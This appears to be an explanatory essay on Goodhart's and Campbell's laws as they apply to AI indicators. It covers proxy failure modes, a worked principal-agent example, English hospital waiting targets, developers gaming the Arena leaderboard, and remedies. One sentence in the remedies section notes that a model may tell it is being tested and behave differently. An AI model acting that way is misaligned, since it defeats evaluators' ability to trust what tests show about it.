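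The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. He argued that the more an indicator guides social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped showing what the pupils knew, as Goodhart's argument predicts. The teaching also got worse, which illustrates Campbell's point that relying on an indicator can damage the process it measures.

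### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and three of them can operate without anyone trying to cheat.

The simplest failure is selection on noise. A measured score is the true quantity plus some error, so the highest scorer has probably had good luck as well as high ability. If chance causes half the variation in AI models' scores, a model that scores 20 points above average is likely to be only about 10 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest failure to fix, because ordinary statistical methods can adjust a high score towards the average by the right amount.

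Extreme values cause more trouble, because a relationship that holds in the usual range can break down outside it, often without warning. For example, a hospital that reports slightly fewer AI errors than its neighbours is probably slightly safer, but one that reports none has probably stopped checking for them. A regulator that rewarded the lowest count would therefore probably reward a hospital that had stopped checking.

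A government can also mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose well-managed firms adopt AI early and also grow quickly. If the government subsidises AI subscriptions to raise the adoption rate, adoption will rise, but productivity may not, because the subsidy doesn't improve management.

The last mechanism is deliberate gaming. Its best-known form, the cobra effect, is named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. AI scores can create the same incentive. The *Leaderboard Changelog* from Arena, a company that ranks AI models, explains a September 2026 change to the company's score for how well models respond to correction. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and a developer could have raised its score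 by making its model worse.

### Rewarding half of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how honest people can produce the same result. In its model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One illustration is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

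A small invented case shows the mechanism. A developer's safety team divides its effort between improving a published safety score (x) and looking for dangers that no test covers yet (y). The team values each unit of either at 6, and the government adds a bonus, b, for each unit of x. Effort is tiring, and more so if the team is already working hard on the other task. The team picks the x and y that maximise

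(6 + b)x + 6y − (x² + y² + xy) / 2

The solution is x = 4 + 4b/3 and y = 4 − 2b/3. Suppose the benefit to the public is x times y, because neither kind of work is much use without the other.

| Bonus | Work on the score | Search for new dangers | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because the team works harder and loses little of the search. With a bonus of 3, the team puts twice as much work into the score as it did with no bonus, but the public is no better off. With a bonus of 6, the team works 50% harder than with no bonus but produces nothing of value. Anyone who saw only the published score would think that safety had improved with each row of the table.

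Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, in general, the harder a worker's other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists. They also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another person the rest. An AI developer could follow this advice by not using the safety score to judge the people who look for unknown dangers.

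### Waiting times in English hospitals

Targets can still do what governments hope. In 2000 the English health service set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned hospital treatment, then cut it in stages to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. According to OHE, a British health economics research organisation, the government published each hospital's performance as a star rating and imposed strong sanctions on managers who did badly, a policy critics called "targets and terror".

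In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the regime. To estimate the policy's effect, they measured the share of people on waiting lists who had waited more than six, nine or 12 months, and subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England. The results were sensitive to whether they used published or unpublished data, but with either, the policy reduced long waits relative to Scotland. In a 2010 follow-up, the same economists looked for the damage that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict and found no apparent decline in other aspects of care.

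The improvement didn't last. By 2019, a larger share of patients were waiting over 18 weeks than at any time since 2008, according to the Health Foundation's *NHS performance and waiting times* (2019). So a target alone could not keep waits short.

There is also reason to expect less from a target for AI than from one for hospital waiting times. A long wait itself harms the patient, so a hospital that really shortens waits does some good, whatever its motives. Most candidate AI indicators are proxies, such as a data centre's computing power or a model's score on a physics test, which benefit nobody directly.

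### Twenty-seven tries at one leaderboard

Arena's ranking of AI models is a closer comparison. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

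Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few large companies tested many versions of a model in private and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had ten private models on the site in early 2025, while university laboratories had none. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models Arena also ranked.

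Publishing the best of many attempts raises a score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best would gain about 21 points on average. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another.

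Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its data, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new people voted after the release. It pointed out that the ranges for the two identical models overlapped. It also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena's system could handle.

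Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of tailoring a model to Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that increasing Arena data from 0% to 70% of a model's training mixture raised its win rate on a test resembling Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. That makes the exact figures less reliable, but Singh and colleagues report that the test's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own. Large developers can also collect more Arena data, since OpenAI and Google models each received about 20% of it.

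Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels a score based on private testing "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the public release. In 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* had applied a similar label only to developers that tested more than ten versions at once. If a developer releases a different model from the one it tested for an early listing, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. But developers may still test several versions, with no fixed limit, and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of versions tested at once, for instance at three.

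### Who could move each number

Some legal duties begin at compute thresholds, but governments have not yet tied large rewards to any candidate for a headline indicator of AI. The table shows what would probably happen if they did.

| Number | Who could move it | Cost of moving it | What would get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Governments, by subsidising data centres; developers, by keeping models just under a threshold | High to raise; low to stay under | Electricity supply; oversight of models below the threshold |
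| Capability scores | Developers, by training for the tests | Low for a large developer | Abilities that no test covers |
| Incident counts | Companies, by not reporting; editors, by searching harder | Almost nothing | Learning from failures |
| Job exposure | Raters, by judging tasks differently; professions, by lobbying over how officials describe their jobs | Low | Help for workers in jobs without a strong lobby |
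| Composite index | Its publisher, by changing weights or scales; governments, by improving the easiest component | Almost nothing for the publisher | Whatever is hardest to improve |

Compute is the hardest of these indicators to inflate, because somebody has to buy the chips. It still isn't a good target, since a country could climb the ranking without falsifying anything by spending billions on data centres that nobody needs. Incident counts would be the worst target, because the easiest way to lower them is to stop recording incidents, and those records would help prevent future accidents. Employers can already choose how many layoffs to attribute to AI, and a tax on such layoffs would give them a reason to attribute them to something else.

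### Remedies

Audits can catch deliberate gaming, but only by people who break or bend the rules. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran a coding test on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than the company had published. OpenAI had altered the test in a way that Reiter thinks could perhaps be justified, but the change made comparisons with other models meaningless. A rerun like this takes few resources, but it would not catch the safety team in the invented example, which broke no rules.

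Secret questions, which now make up most of the Intelligence Index, stop developers from training on the answers, but they also stop outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. A publisher can reduce this problem by releasing each set of questions after retiring it. Secrecy may also fail if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. When Arena announced new funding in October, it gave this as a reason why fixed tests stop working, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Changing the tests frequently helps with both problems but sacrifices comparisons over time.

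Independent publishers have less reason to please the people they measure. The World Bank ranked its own member governments in *Doing Business*, and that relationship led to the pressure on its staff. Arena calls for a neutral third party to test AI and says it is taking on that role. But Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, and its customers include the developers it ranks. That isn't evidence of bias, but a publicly funded statistical office would not have to answer questions about whether its customers influence its rankings.

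Paired indicators deal directly with neglected work. If the government in the example could reward both kinds of safety work with a bonus of 1.5, the team would do five units of each, and the public benefit would be 25 instead of 18. But nobody can count undiscovered dangers. Outside experts could judge the search for them instead, but a large reward for impressing the experts would create a new target. Pairs work better when both quantities can be counted, as with incidents and the amount of use.

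The remaining remedy is to publish a number but attach no reward or penalty to it. This is probably the safest course for a new AI indicator, and researchers would learn more about its faults while nobody was trying to exploit them. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the vote count, despite elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had hardly used the census. But the remedy may not last, because a headline indicator exists to attract attention, which is already a kind of reward. Although nobody pays a developer for topping Arena's ranking, Meta prepared a special version of a model for it.

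### When gaming is a fair price

Defenders of headline numbers can reply that people game every indicator that matters, so only one that everybody ignores would escape gaming. English patients did get treated sooner. Arena's votes do show developers something about what users like, and it would be odd to reject the ranking because companies try to do well in it. On this view, publishers should accept some gaming as they accept some measurement error.

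The invented example of the safety team partly supports this, since a small bonus left the public better off even though the team neglected some of its other work. So whether gaming is worth tolerating depends on how much of it there is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If such gaps are common enough, people who keep raising the measure can damage the goal.

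A publisher could tell which form of gaming it faces by keeping a second measure that nobody is rewarded for improving. For capability scores, this could be the success rate on ordinary tasks from a changing random sample of companies. For incident counts, it could be harms found in hospital records or insurance claims. If both measures improve, the gaming is tolerable. If the indicator improves for several years while the second measure stays flat, the attention to the indicator is wasted, and if the second measure gets worse, the indicator is doing harm. The publisher should say in advance how large a gap would make it withdraw the indicator, because once the gap appears, some people will have a lot to lose from the withdrawal.
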